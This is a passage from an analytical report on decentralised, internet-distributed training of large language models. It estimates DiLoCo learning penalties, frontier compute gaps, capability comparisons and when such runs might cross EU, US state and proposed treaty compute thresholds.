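| 35M | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550M | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3B | 2.460 | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4B | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4B | 2.224 | −0.2% | +0.3% | — |
| 10B | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | — |

More copies make the result worse, but the difference shrinks as the model grows. With two copies, DiLoCo overtakes data parallelism at 2.4 billion parameters. This is partly because DiLoCo's outer step helps even when there is nothing to average. With a single copy, DiLoCo had a lower loss than data parallelism at every size.

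These percentages look tiny, but loss falls so slowly with compute that they matter. Charles and colleagues found that the loss from data parallelism was proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. Training tokens rose in proportion to N, so compute rose with N², and loss was proportional to compute^−0.0477. Turning this around gives

learning penalty = (loss with DiLoCo ÷ loss without)^21

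With eight copies of a 2.4-billion-parameter model, the loss was 1.1 per cent higher. That corresponds to a compute penalty of about 1.25, equivalent to losing a fifth of the compute. The penalty was about 2.2 for the 35-million-parameter model.

Google's later experiments suggest that training with eight copies may waste even less computation at larger model sizes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 per cent on text tests with eight copies and 70.1 per cent with ordinary data parallelism. Results were also similar for a 9-billion-parameter model. Test scores are noisier than loss, though, so they might not reveal a difference in loss of a fraction of a per cent.

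The penalty may not keep shrinking as models grow. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each number of copies, and these curves imply that DiLoCo should match the loss of data parallelism at about 4 billion parameters with four copies and at about 10 billion with eight. But when they trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with four copies, the loss was still about 0.3 per cent higher than with data parallelism, a gap no smaller than at 2.4 billion. They had not tuned the settings directly for these larger models, which may explain some of the gap.

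### From eight copies to 10,000

Epoch AI has used these results to estimate the penalty for a much larger network. It reads them as showing that going from one node to eight costs a factor of 1.5 in compute, and assumes that every further eightfold increase costs the same factor again. Since 10,000 is 8 multiplied by itself about 4.4 times,

penalty for 10,000 nodes = 1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

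A run across 10,000 nodes would then need six times as much compute as a data-centre run of the same quality. Epoch AI calls this a naive calculation. Charles and colleagues never tested more than eight copies, so the estimate extrapolates to a network 1,250 times larger than any they tested. They measured the effect of one eightfold increase, from one copy to eight, and the estimate assumes that the next three and a half eightfold increases would each have the same effect.

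This estimate depends heavily on the penalty assumed for eight copies. If training with eight copies takes only 1.25 times as much compute as training with one, as the results for 2.4-billion-parameter models suggest, the same rule gives a factor of 2.7 for 10,000 copies. Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their DiLoCo results, with loss proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where M is the number of copies. If compute again grows with N², the penalty relative to a single copy is about M^0.236, or 1.6 for eight copies and 8.8 for 10,000.

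| Copies of the model | Penalty by Epoch AI's rule | Penalty from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 17 (average for Covenant-72B) | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 280 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 8.8 |

Both columns assume that the penalty follows a power law, so each doubling of the number of copies multiplies the penalty by the same factor. Charles and colleagues tested four kinds of formula by using each to predict the results for their 2.4-billion-parameter models from their other results. The simple power law did worst, although none of the errors was large. They leave open which formula is right.

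By Epoch AI's rule, Covenant-72B trained at about 55 per cent (0.945 ÷ 1.7) of the effective speed the same chips could have achieved in one place. This figure is a guess rather than a measurement. Covenant-72B scored about as well as K2, a model trained in a data centre with slightly more compute, so there is no sign of a much heavier penalty. The comparison is limited, however, because the two models had different training data.

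A run of 1e25 FLOP would take about 20 times the compute of Covenant-72B's training run. At the speed Covenant AI's nodes achieved, about 280 nodes could complete it in 100 days, or about 100 nodes in nine months. With so few nodes, the estimated penalty is a factor of 2.5 to 4, compared with 6 to 9 for 10,000 nodes. The resulting model would be about as good as one trained with 2.5e24 to 4e24 FLOP in a data centre.

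Besides drift, a very large number of copies creates a problem with batch size. The nodes divide each batch of text between them, and a batch that is too large wastes computation. DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than data parallelism, but the best batch size grows only slowly with the number of copies. The formula fitted by Charles and colleagues implies that going from one copy to 10,000 increases the best batch size about 23-fold, so each node's share would fall to less than a four-hundredth of what a single node would handle alone. Fast servers would finish their share almost immediately, then either sit idle or process text that adds little to the model.

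This matters less for home computers than it might seem, because it depends on the number of copies of the model rather than the number of machines. If 80 computers share each copy, 8,000 computers hold only 100 copies.

### Sending updates while training continues

Compression shortens the pauses between rounds. Another approach is to remove them by spreading communication across the round. In basic DiLoCo, the nodes send nothing for most of a round, then all send their whole updates at once while their chips sit idle. Google DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges them in turn. With 24 fragments and 24 steps per round, the nodes exchange one fragment at every step, which cuts peak traffic to a 24th without changing the total.

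The nodes also keep training while a fragment is in transit, and merge the shared version into their copies a few steps later. By then it is slightly out of date, but this has little effect on quality if the delay is short. For INTELLECT-1, exchanging the whole model between continents took 469 seconds. At the same speed, exchanging one of 24 fragments would take about 20 seconds, less than the 23 seconds of a single training step, so in principle the nodes could avoid nearly all the waiting.

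Developers could use the saved time to train a larger model over the same connections. Suppose the model becomes n times larger and the training text grows in proportion. Exchanges then take n times as long. Epoch AI assumes that the batch size grows by n^0.3 and that the network's computing speed grows by n², so that the run takes no longer overall. The computing time per round therefore changes by a factor of

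n × n^0.3 ÷ n² = n^−0.7

The computing time per round gets shorter as the network grows. By Epoch AI's figures, INTELLECT-1 computed for 38 minutes per round and then synchronised for about 7. For a model n times as large, synchronisation would take 7 × n minutes and computation 38 × n^−0.7 minutes. Streaming can overlap the exchange completely with computation until the two times are equal, at n ≈ 2.7, which Epoch AI rounds down to a model twice as large. Better software alone therefore does not solve the communication problem for good, because each increase in computing speed leaves less time to send a larger update.

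### Slow and unreliable nodes

Streaming DiLoCo makes every node wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, avoids this by having a central program merge fragments from whichever nodes have sent them. Google tested it on eight groups of chips from two different generations. The slowest groups ran 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added a further 10 per cent of variation in speed. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model under three sets of rules. "Useful time" is the share of the chips' time spent on training.

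| Rule for merging updates | Useful time | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Go ahead as soon as one reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Go ahead after one reports, plus a short grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The middle row shows that eliminating waiting can lose more in learning than it saves. If the program merges each group's update as soon as it arrives, most merges contain only one group's work. The grace period solves this by using spare time. A fragment has two training steps to reach the central program and return, so if the exchange takes less time than that, the program can spend some of the remainder waiting for updates from more groups while the groups keep training.

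The program also gives each group a weight of

tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

A group that takes half as many steps with batches of the normal size gets half the weight. A group that takes the normal number of steps with half-sized batches, because some of its chips have failed, gets a quarter of the weight. Google also changed how the program averages updates. When updates point in different directions, they partly cancel out, and their average is shorter than a typical update. The program therefore averages their lengths and directions separately, which improved results when there were more groups.

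With simulated failures at the rate Google assumed for 1.2 million chips, eight groups lost 12 per cent of their useful time, but the finished model scored about as well as one trained without failures.

Google also tested the use of spare chips. It trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips and added up to twelve more at intervals, to simulate chips that are free only at certain times of day. With all twelve added, training took 62 per cent of the time needed with the original four groups alone, and the model's scores were no worse. No method could have got below 50 per cent, because half of the computation was set to run on the original four groups. Ordinary data parallelism took 80 per cent, and became slower when only a few groups joined.

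Running such a system on home computers would be much harder. Pluralis found that an Nvidia 3090 was about six times faster than a T4, a far larger difference in speed than in Google's experiment. A computer that has been offline must also download a fresh copy of the model before it can rejoin, which takes far longer over a home connection than inside Google's network.

### Models that do not fit on one machine

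In all the methods above, every node holds a complete copy of the model. Most home computers have too little memory to take part in this way, however good their connections are. For each parameter, a node stores the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages kept by AdamW, the usual optimiser. Even at 16 bits per number, that is 8 bytes per parameter, or 576 gigabytes for a 72-billion-parameter model. A 3090 has 24 gigabytes, enough for about 3 billion parameters before counting working space. SparseLoCo also needs memory for changes it hasn't yet sent. Covenant AI's nodes saved space by moving these unsent changes off the chips during training and moving the optimiser's averages off while they prepared an update.

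The alternative is to divide the model into stages, as Pluralis does, with several participants holding each stage. In this arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, participants exchange data only with neighboring stages. Long and colleagues point out that this avoids the heavy all-to-all traffic common in other ways of splitting a model. In 2023, Ryabinin and colleagues showed how to use pipeline parallelism with unreliable machines and slow connections, in a method called SWARM.

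In a model shaped like Covenant-72B, each layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, a passage of 2,048 tokens comes to 268 megabits. A home computer that uploads at 60 megabits per second would need about 4.5 seconds to send this to the next stage, and another 4.5 to send the corrections back to the previous one. A 3090 graphics card running at 30 per cent of its peak speed would do the training computation for one layer in about one second, so it would be idle nearly 90 per cent of the time.

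Pluralis addresses this by forcing the numbers that pass between stages into a small subspace, so a much shorter list is enough to reconstruct them. According to Epoch AI, this reduces the data up to 100-fold. With a 100-fold reduction, the nine seconds of uploading in the example would shrink to less than a tenth of a second. Communication would then take much less time than computation, even over a home connection.

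Splitting the model does not eliminate the other sources of lost computation. With one layer on each computer, as in the example, a single copy of the 80-layer model would occupy 80 computers, or 40 if each held two layers. The slowest stage would limit the speed of the others. To keep all the stages busy, the network must process many passages at once. Computers that hold the same stage must also average their changes from time to time, so their versions can drift apart just as whole copies do. Nobody has published measurements of the learning penalty for such networks comparable to those for DiLoCo.

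The start-up Spheroid Labs has proposed a more radical way to save memory. DiLoCo and similar methods require each participant to hold and train the full model, as Toth and Oprisa (2026) point out in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*. In their method, each computer trains one block of layers to recover the correct text from a version with random noise added. Different blocks learn to handle different amounts of noise, and the finished model runs them in sequence. The computers do not need to pass results between blocks during training.

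In a small test with only three blocks, the model's loss was 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for an ordinary model trained as a whole. In shorter runs with the same total number of layers, the loss was 2.20 with three blocks of four layers and 2.73 with twelve blocks of one layer. Smaller blocks need less memory, so the method worked worst in the form that would suit the weakest computers. In a simulated network, late updates had almost no effect on the loss when 86 per cent of updates arrived in time, but raised it from 1.91 to 2.16 when only 61 per cent did.

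### What nobody has tried

In November 2026 the company Core Automation described a training run across two sites about 9,000 miles apart. The distance hardly matters when nodes exchange updates minutes apart, because light in an optical fibre covers it in less than a tenth of a second. The capacity of the link matters much more. Core Automation reported a capacity of 25 gigabits per second, more than 400 times the speed of a typical home upload.

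That is close to what a large run between data centres would need. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, nodes training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 and exchanging updates every 300 steps needed 28 gigabits per second for 95 per cent utilisation and 1.7 gigabits per second for 50 per cent. Core Automation's run is therefore better evidence for companies linking distant data centres than for networks of home computers. Because it used only two sites, it also cannot show how learning suffers when there are hundreds of copies of the model.

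No known internet-distributed run has used even a twentieth of 1e25 FLOP, and no known pretraining run has averaged updates from thousands of complete copies of a model. Covenant AI accepted updates from at most 20 copies at a time. Pluralis used more than 1,700 graphics cards, but each held only part of a 7.5-billion-parameter model. INTELLECT-2 had more than 800 nodes, but they mostly generated attempts at problems, which a central group used for training.

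Developers have also not combined all the techniques in one large run. Covenant-72B combined rare exchanges, sparse updates and 2-bit numbers, more than anyone had done at that size, but it did not stream fragments during training or split the model between participants. Epoch AI expects some untested combinations to fail, but thinks enough options exist to keep slow connections from limiting the size of runs soon.

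SparseLoCo relies on each node storing the changes it hasn't yet sent, which is one likely source of problems. No other node has a copy, so those changes are lost if the node leaves. Covenant AI's nodes were expensive servers that earned money by staying. Home computers would come and go far more often, and might leave before their smaller changes had grown large enough to send.

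## How far ahead the frontier is, and whether compute is the right measure

The thousandfold gap behind most forecasts of parity comes from dividing Grok 4's training compute by Covenant-72B's. Covenant AI published its model's size and token count, so anyone can check Covenant-72B's compute. Frontier developers rarely publish either figure, and the 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 is an outside estimate by Epoch AI.

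### Estimates for other leading models

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 4e24 FLOP, only eight times that of Covenant-72B. Its figure for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is 4e25 FLOP, a speculative guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent little compute on the later stages of training. Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 1e26 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

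Anthropic has since given a rough figure for the compute used to train its own models. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote on X that many of them took far less and that outsiders tend to guess too high. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 describes those posts in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

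The total apparently includes reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, says McCandlish confirmed this in a reply on X. The evidence is second-hand, but the point matters because a figure for pretraining alone could have left out a great deal of later computation. Anthropic also has a stake in the subject, because it has argued since June for a lower legal compute threshold.

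The exceptions to "most" may be the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from prices and hardware, replies to backslashN that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 1e26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov considers 3e26 FLOP as an example for the first Fable 5 model, and guesses 1.5e27 FLOP for the larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027.

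Nesov's own revisions show how fragile such estimates are. Before the disclosure, Nesov thought Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 650 billion parameters for each token and trained on 120 tokens per parameter. Nesov now thinks 450 billion and 60 are more likely. With the usual formula, the two versions come to

6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0e26 FLOP

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3e25 FLOP

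Moderate changes to two assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter. Estimates for other companies' models could easily be wrong by as much.

### The gap recalculated

If the frontier is 1e26 FLOP, Covenant-72B is about 200 times behind rather than 1,000. The table applies the years-to-parity formula to four possible values for frontier compute, assuming it keeps growing fivefold a year. The last row uses the compute the largest run would have in December 2026 if that growth had continued since Grok 4's release in July 2025.

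| Largest frontier run (FLOP) | Basis | Gap | Years at 20-fold internet growth | At 14-fold | At 10-fold | At 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 | Anthropic's upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 200 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 7.6 | Never |
| 3e26 | Nesov's example for Fable 5 | 600 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 9.2 | Never |
| 5e26 | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 10 | Never |
| 5e27 | Trend since Grok 4 | 10,000 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 13 | Never |

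If internet-distributed runs grow 20-fold a year, the choice of which frontier run to compare them with changes the date of parity by less than three years. If they grow fivefold a year, as they did from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the choice doesn't affect the date.

However, the first row is hard to reconcile with fivefold yearly growth at the frontier. OpenAI used roughly 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4 in early 2023. If the best models of late 2026 took 1e26 FLOP, the compute behind leading models grew only fivefold in 3.7 years, or about 1.55-fold a year. If the frontier kept growing at that rate, internet-distributed runs growing fivefold a year would catch up in about four and a half years.

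This is the most optimistic conclusion an advocate could draw from the disclosure, and it is probably too optimistic because it treats the Anthropic models that used less compute as the whole frontier. Anthropic's strongest models and those of other companies may have used much more. But it shows that the frontier's growth rate is as uncertain as its level, and the growth rate affects the forecast more.

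### Equal compute does not mean equal capability

The disclosure did not narrow the capability gap between Covenant-72B and Claude. If Claude took less compute to train than outsiders thought, then Anthropic gets more capability from each operation than they assumed, and a network would have to match Anthropic's methods as well as its compute to produce an equally capable model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives one way to compare models directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which places models and tests on a single scale:

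score of model m on test b = σ(slope of b × (capability of m − difficulty of b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise beyond that point. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests they did take. It reduces each model to one number, which hides differences such as being strong in coding but weak with images.

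On the original scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Grok 4 scored 2.51, level with OpenAI's o3 and behind GPT-5 at 2.65. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI had pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. On the index, Grok 4 is well ahead of Claude Opus 4, which scored 2.26. Still, Grok 4 had no clear lead despite its compute, and Epoch AI suspects that both Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. Dividing Grok 4's compute by Covenant-72B's may therefore exaggerate how much compute a network needs to match Grok 4's capability.

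The public version of the index uses larger numbers. INTELLECT-1 scores about 98 on it, close to the score of a conventional model trained with similar compute. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released a year later, scored 154, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Compute predicts capability much less well when the developers' methods differ or the models are years apart.

Covenant-72B is at least three years behind the frontier. It performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in mid-2023 and which was not the best model even then. Being an open model explains little of this lag, because openly downloadable models as a group have trailed the best closed models by only about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

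Companies also keep stronger models than the ones they sell. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. According to an online profile of Epoch AI, these scores come from mostly private tests and are not directly comparable with the public index. But they mean a network that matched the best public model would still be behind the frontier.

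### How much better methods help small projects

As algorithmic efficiency improves, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that it improves about sixfold a year, at the top of the two- to sixfold range that Epoch AI gives elsewhere. At that rate, a network with access to all the improvements could reach the same capability as a frontier run less than four years later, with a thousandth of the compute.

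Covenant-72B seems to have benefited much less than that. It came out about 2.7 years after LLaMA-2-70B, which used 1.75 times as much compute. Threefold annual gains would have cut the compute needed about 20-fold over that period, and sixfold gains more than 100-fold. The shortfall is too large to ignore, although the comparison is crude because the tests are old and the two models have different strengths.

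Part of the explanation may be that small projects gain less from new methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training recipes and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and used them to train small models, with up to 1e19 FLOP. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, the total gain is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

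If progress cuts the compute needed 1.9-fold a year, 2.7 years of progress would cut it about 5.7-fold. By Epoch AI's rule, drift between the nodes' copies of the model could have raised the compute Covenant-72B needed 1.7-fold, which would reduce the saving to about 3.3-fold. That is much closer to the 1.75-fold saving Covenant AI achieved.

Many improvements also have little effect in small runs and a large one in big runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 1e20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 1e25 FLOP. If real methods behave like this, a growing network would gain efficiency as well as compute, but until it grows, the developers with the largest runs benefit most.

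### Copying the frontier

A method helps a network catch up only if the network gains more from it than frontier developers do. Epoch AI examines how far developers with about a tenth of the frontier's compute can make up for the shortfall. Its findings apply even more strongly to networks with far less compute.

One way to catch up is to copy what the leaders have discovered. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies followed o1 with reasoning models within months, some using several times less compute. Copying takes far fewer resources than discovery because the copier knows the idea works. But the leaders can also copy any method that a small project publishes, and they keep advancing while the copier trains its model.

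Small projects could gain more from training on a stronger model's answers, a practice often called distillation. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to other models. A network could easily supply the 1.7e21 FLOP needed to train a model the size of Covenant-72B on that many tokens, which is less than half a per cent of the compute originally used to train Covenant-72B.

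Distillation works less well for small models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1 and 33.8 per cent. Distilled models may also do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere. In addition, a company can refuse to sell access to its best model. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A network 200 or 1,000 times behind in compute would therefore still be far from the frontier.

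Frontier developers are also better placed to find new methods. They spend most of their compute on experiments, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after Epoch AI adjusts for living costs. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. At the price per operation that Covenant-72B's participants would have paid, a run of 1e26 FLOP would cost about $330 million, or 3 per cent of that quarter's bill. Much of the rest of the bill pays for serving customers, but some pays for the experiments that make a cheap final run possible.

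One simple model of this process appears in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, a group with as many equally good researchers as Anthropic but a hundredth of its research compute would progress about one-eighth as fast. The exponents are assumed rather than measured, and the formula leaves out copying, but it explains why a network could raise enough money for one large run and still produce a weaker model.

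A rough calculation combines these effects:

effective gap = compute gap × learning penalty × (yearly efficiency gain)^(years behind in methods)

Suppose a network starts from the smaller gap of 200, loses a factor of 1.7 to drift, and uses methods a year older than Anthropic's. If methods improve threefold a year, the effective gap is 200 × 1.7 × 3, or about 1,000. If they improve sixfold, it is about 2,000. A one-year lag in methods is therefore enough to cancel the reduction in the gap that the disclosure seemed to show. Distillation could then narrow the gap severalfold.

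### Reinforcement learning and the case for distribution

Reinforcement learning is the part of frontier training best suited to the internet, since most of the machines only generate attempts at problems and send back text. It also accounts for much of the progress of 2024 and 2025. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss reflects only how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. The next table compares this loss with Anthropic's capability score, using figures that 机器之心 reports. Lower loss is better, but the two companies in the table measure it on different text, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

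| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI raised the score by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3.

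If reinforcement learning kept taking a larger share of training compute, a network could do more of the work without fast links. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, generating attempts at problems used four times as much compute as updating the model, or 80 per cent of the total. If a frontier run spent half its compute on reinforcement learning with the same split, remote machines could do 40 per cent of the whole run with little communication. If it spent 90 per cent, they could do 72 per cent. The 50 and 90 per cent shares are illustrative, since developers do not publish the real ones.

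The machines would still need a lot of memory. Writing attempts takes less memory than training, because there are no gradients or optimiser averages to store, but the whole model has to fit. At 8 bits per number, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes, as much as 42 Nvidia 3090 cards hold. Each site would also have to receive a new version of the model after every update, which would take more than half an hour at 4 gigabits per second. Small data centres can manage this, but most homes can't.

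A network would also need good practice problems. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with its own tasks and scoring, according to 机器之心. Faults in such environments caused some of Anthropic's recent problems with model behaviour. An open network would have to build its own collection and stop participants from sending back false results. Frontier developers could also use the same loose connections to spread reinforcement learning across their own data centres.

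Reinforcement learning's share may not keep growing, either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Claude's loss, which had not changed across the three Sonnet models in the table, fell from 0.279 to 0.237 by Fable 5.2. Pretraining is again a major source of progress, and it is the harder stage to spread over the internet. An agreement to limit pretraining could reverse this shift, since Kaplan expects that developers would then rely more on reinforcement learning.

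A network could skip pretraining by starting with a strong open model, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2. Open models are only four months behind the closed frontier, so this is the fastest way for a network to get near frontier capability, perhaps long before it matches the frontier in compute. But most of the compute used to train such a model would come from someone else's data centre, and the network would depend on companies continuing to publish their best models.

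## Which legal compute thresholds such runs could cross, and who would answer for them

Internet-distributed runs could come under laws written for frontier models long before they match the frontier, because frontier training compute grows every year while legal compute thresholds stay the same until they are amended. Covenant-72B used only about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, but that was nearly a twentieth of the EU's main threshold.

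### Where the thresholds lie

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A provider is, roughly, anyone who develops a model or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. Providers must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 1e23 FLOP to train and can generate text, audio, images or video. That threshold comes from the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes are non-binding. Covenant-72B and Consilience took more compute than the threshold, and INTELLECT-1 took slightly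 less.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", or a danger of large-scale harm. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. It must notify the Commission again if its argument turns out to rest on incomplete or outdated information, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

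Three US states use a higher threshold of 1e26 operations. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, under the amendments in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* phases in its duties for the largest developers in 2027 and 2028. All three laws define a "frontier model" in almost the same words and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, as well as the original training run.

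Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

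| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule | Status | Covenant-72B's compute compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e22 | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | Proposal | 48 times |
| 1e23 | EU: general-purpose model | In force, non-binding figure | 4.8 times |
| 1e24 | Scher and colleagues: ban | Proposal | 48 per cent |
| 1e25 | EU: presumed systemic risk | In force | 4.8 per cent |
| 1e26 | California: frontier model | In force | 0.48 per cent |
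| 1e26 | New York and Illinois: frontier model | From 2027 | 0.48 per cent |

### What the proposed treaty would mean for a network

Scher and colleagues chose 1e24 FLOP because they expect models trained with less to be safe with present methods. DeepSeek v3 used 3e24 FLOP, so the threshold leaves some margin for better methods. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The lower threshold of 1e22 FLOP is about what 16 H100s can do in a week, so hobbyists would be unlikely to cross it by accident.

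Covenant-72B would fall in the treaty's monitored band, where a run would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors physically present at the training facility. The inspectors would see all the code and data beforehand and allow only methods on an approved list. A run with at least 70 participants, who could join or leave at any time, has no single facility to inspect.

The treaty would also require owners to keep any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Each of Covenant-72B's participants used eight B200s, which have the computing power of about 18 H100s, so each would have crossed this threshold alone. The draft also treats chips in different places as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Under that definition, 54 networked gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each would cross the memory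 threshold, even if they belonged to 54 different people. In practice, the treaty would prohibit open-entry training at Covenant-72B's size.

Networks that build on existing models would face a tighter limit. The treaty would allow at most 1e23 FLOP of further training on any model that predates it. Covenant AI could therefore continue training Covenant-72B with only about a fifth of the compute it has already used on the model.

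### When a run could cross each threshold

The time until a run reaches a threshold follows from the same arithmetic as the time to parity:

years = ln(threshold ÷ 4.8e23) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

The table starts from Covenant-72B's release in March 2026. If compute grows 20-fold a year, the largest run would reach 1e25 FLOP after about one year and 1e26 FLOP after 1.8 years. If it grows fivefold a year, the largest run would reach those thresholds after 1.9 and 3.3 years.

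| Threshold (FLOP) | 20-fold growth | 10-fold growth | 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | June 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| 1e25 | March 2027 | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| 1e26 | December 2027 | July 2028 | July 2029 |

All the dates in the first row have passed, and no known internet-distributed run has reached 1e24 FLOP, so the dates in the other rows are probably too early. If growth resumed in December 2026 from Covenant-72B's level, they would all be nine months later. At fivefold growth, a run would then cross the EU's threshold in the autumn of 2028 and the US states' threshold in the spring of 2030.

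A single well-funded project could cross the EU's threshold much sooner. At the price per operation estimated for Covenant-72B, a run of 1e25 FLOP would cost about $33 million, less than half of what Nous Research was hoping to raise in 2026. It would take nine months on about 100 servers with eight B200s each, six times as many servers as Covenant AI used on average. A run of 1e26 FLOP would need ten times as much money and hardware. That is more than these projects have attempted, but far less than they would need to match the frontier.

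A 100-day run at Folding@home's peak speed would reach twice the EU's threshold but only a fifth of California's. At a more realistic 30 per cent of that speed, the network would need more than five months to reach the EU's threshold of 1e25. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin would pass every threshold in the table.

### The same number of operations can produce a weaker model

All these rules are based on the number of operations used in training, regardless of how much the model learns from them. A run of 1e25 FLOP across 280 nodes might produce a model only about as good as one trained with 3e24 FLOP in a data centre, because the nodes' copies of the model drift apart. DeepSeek v3 was trained with about 3e24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. The network's model would be above the threshold, although it might be no better than DeepSeek v3.

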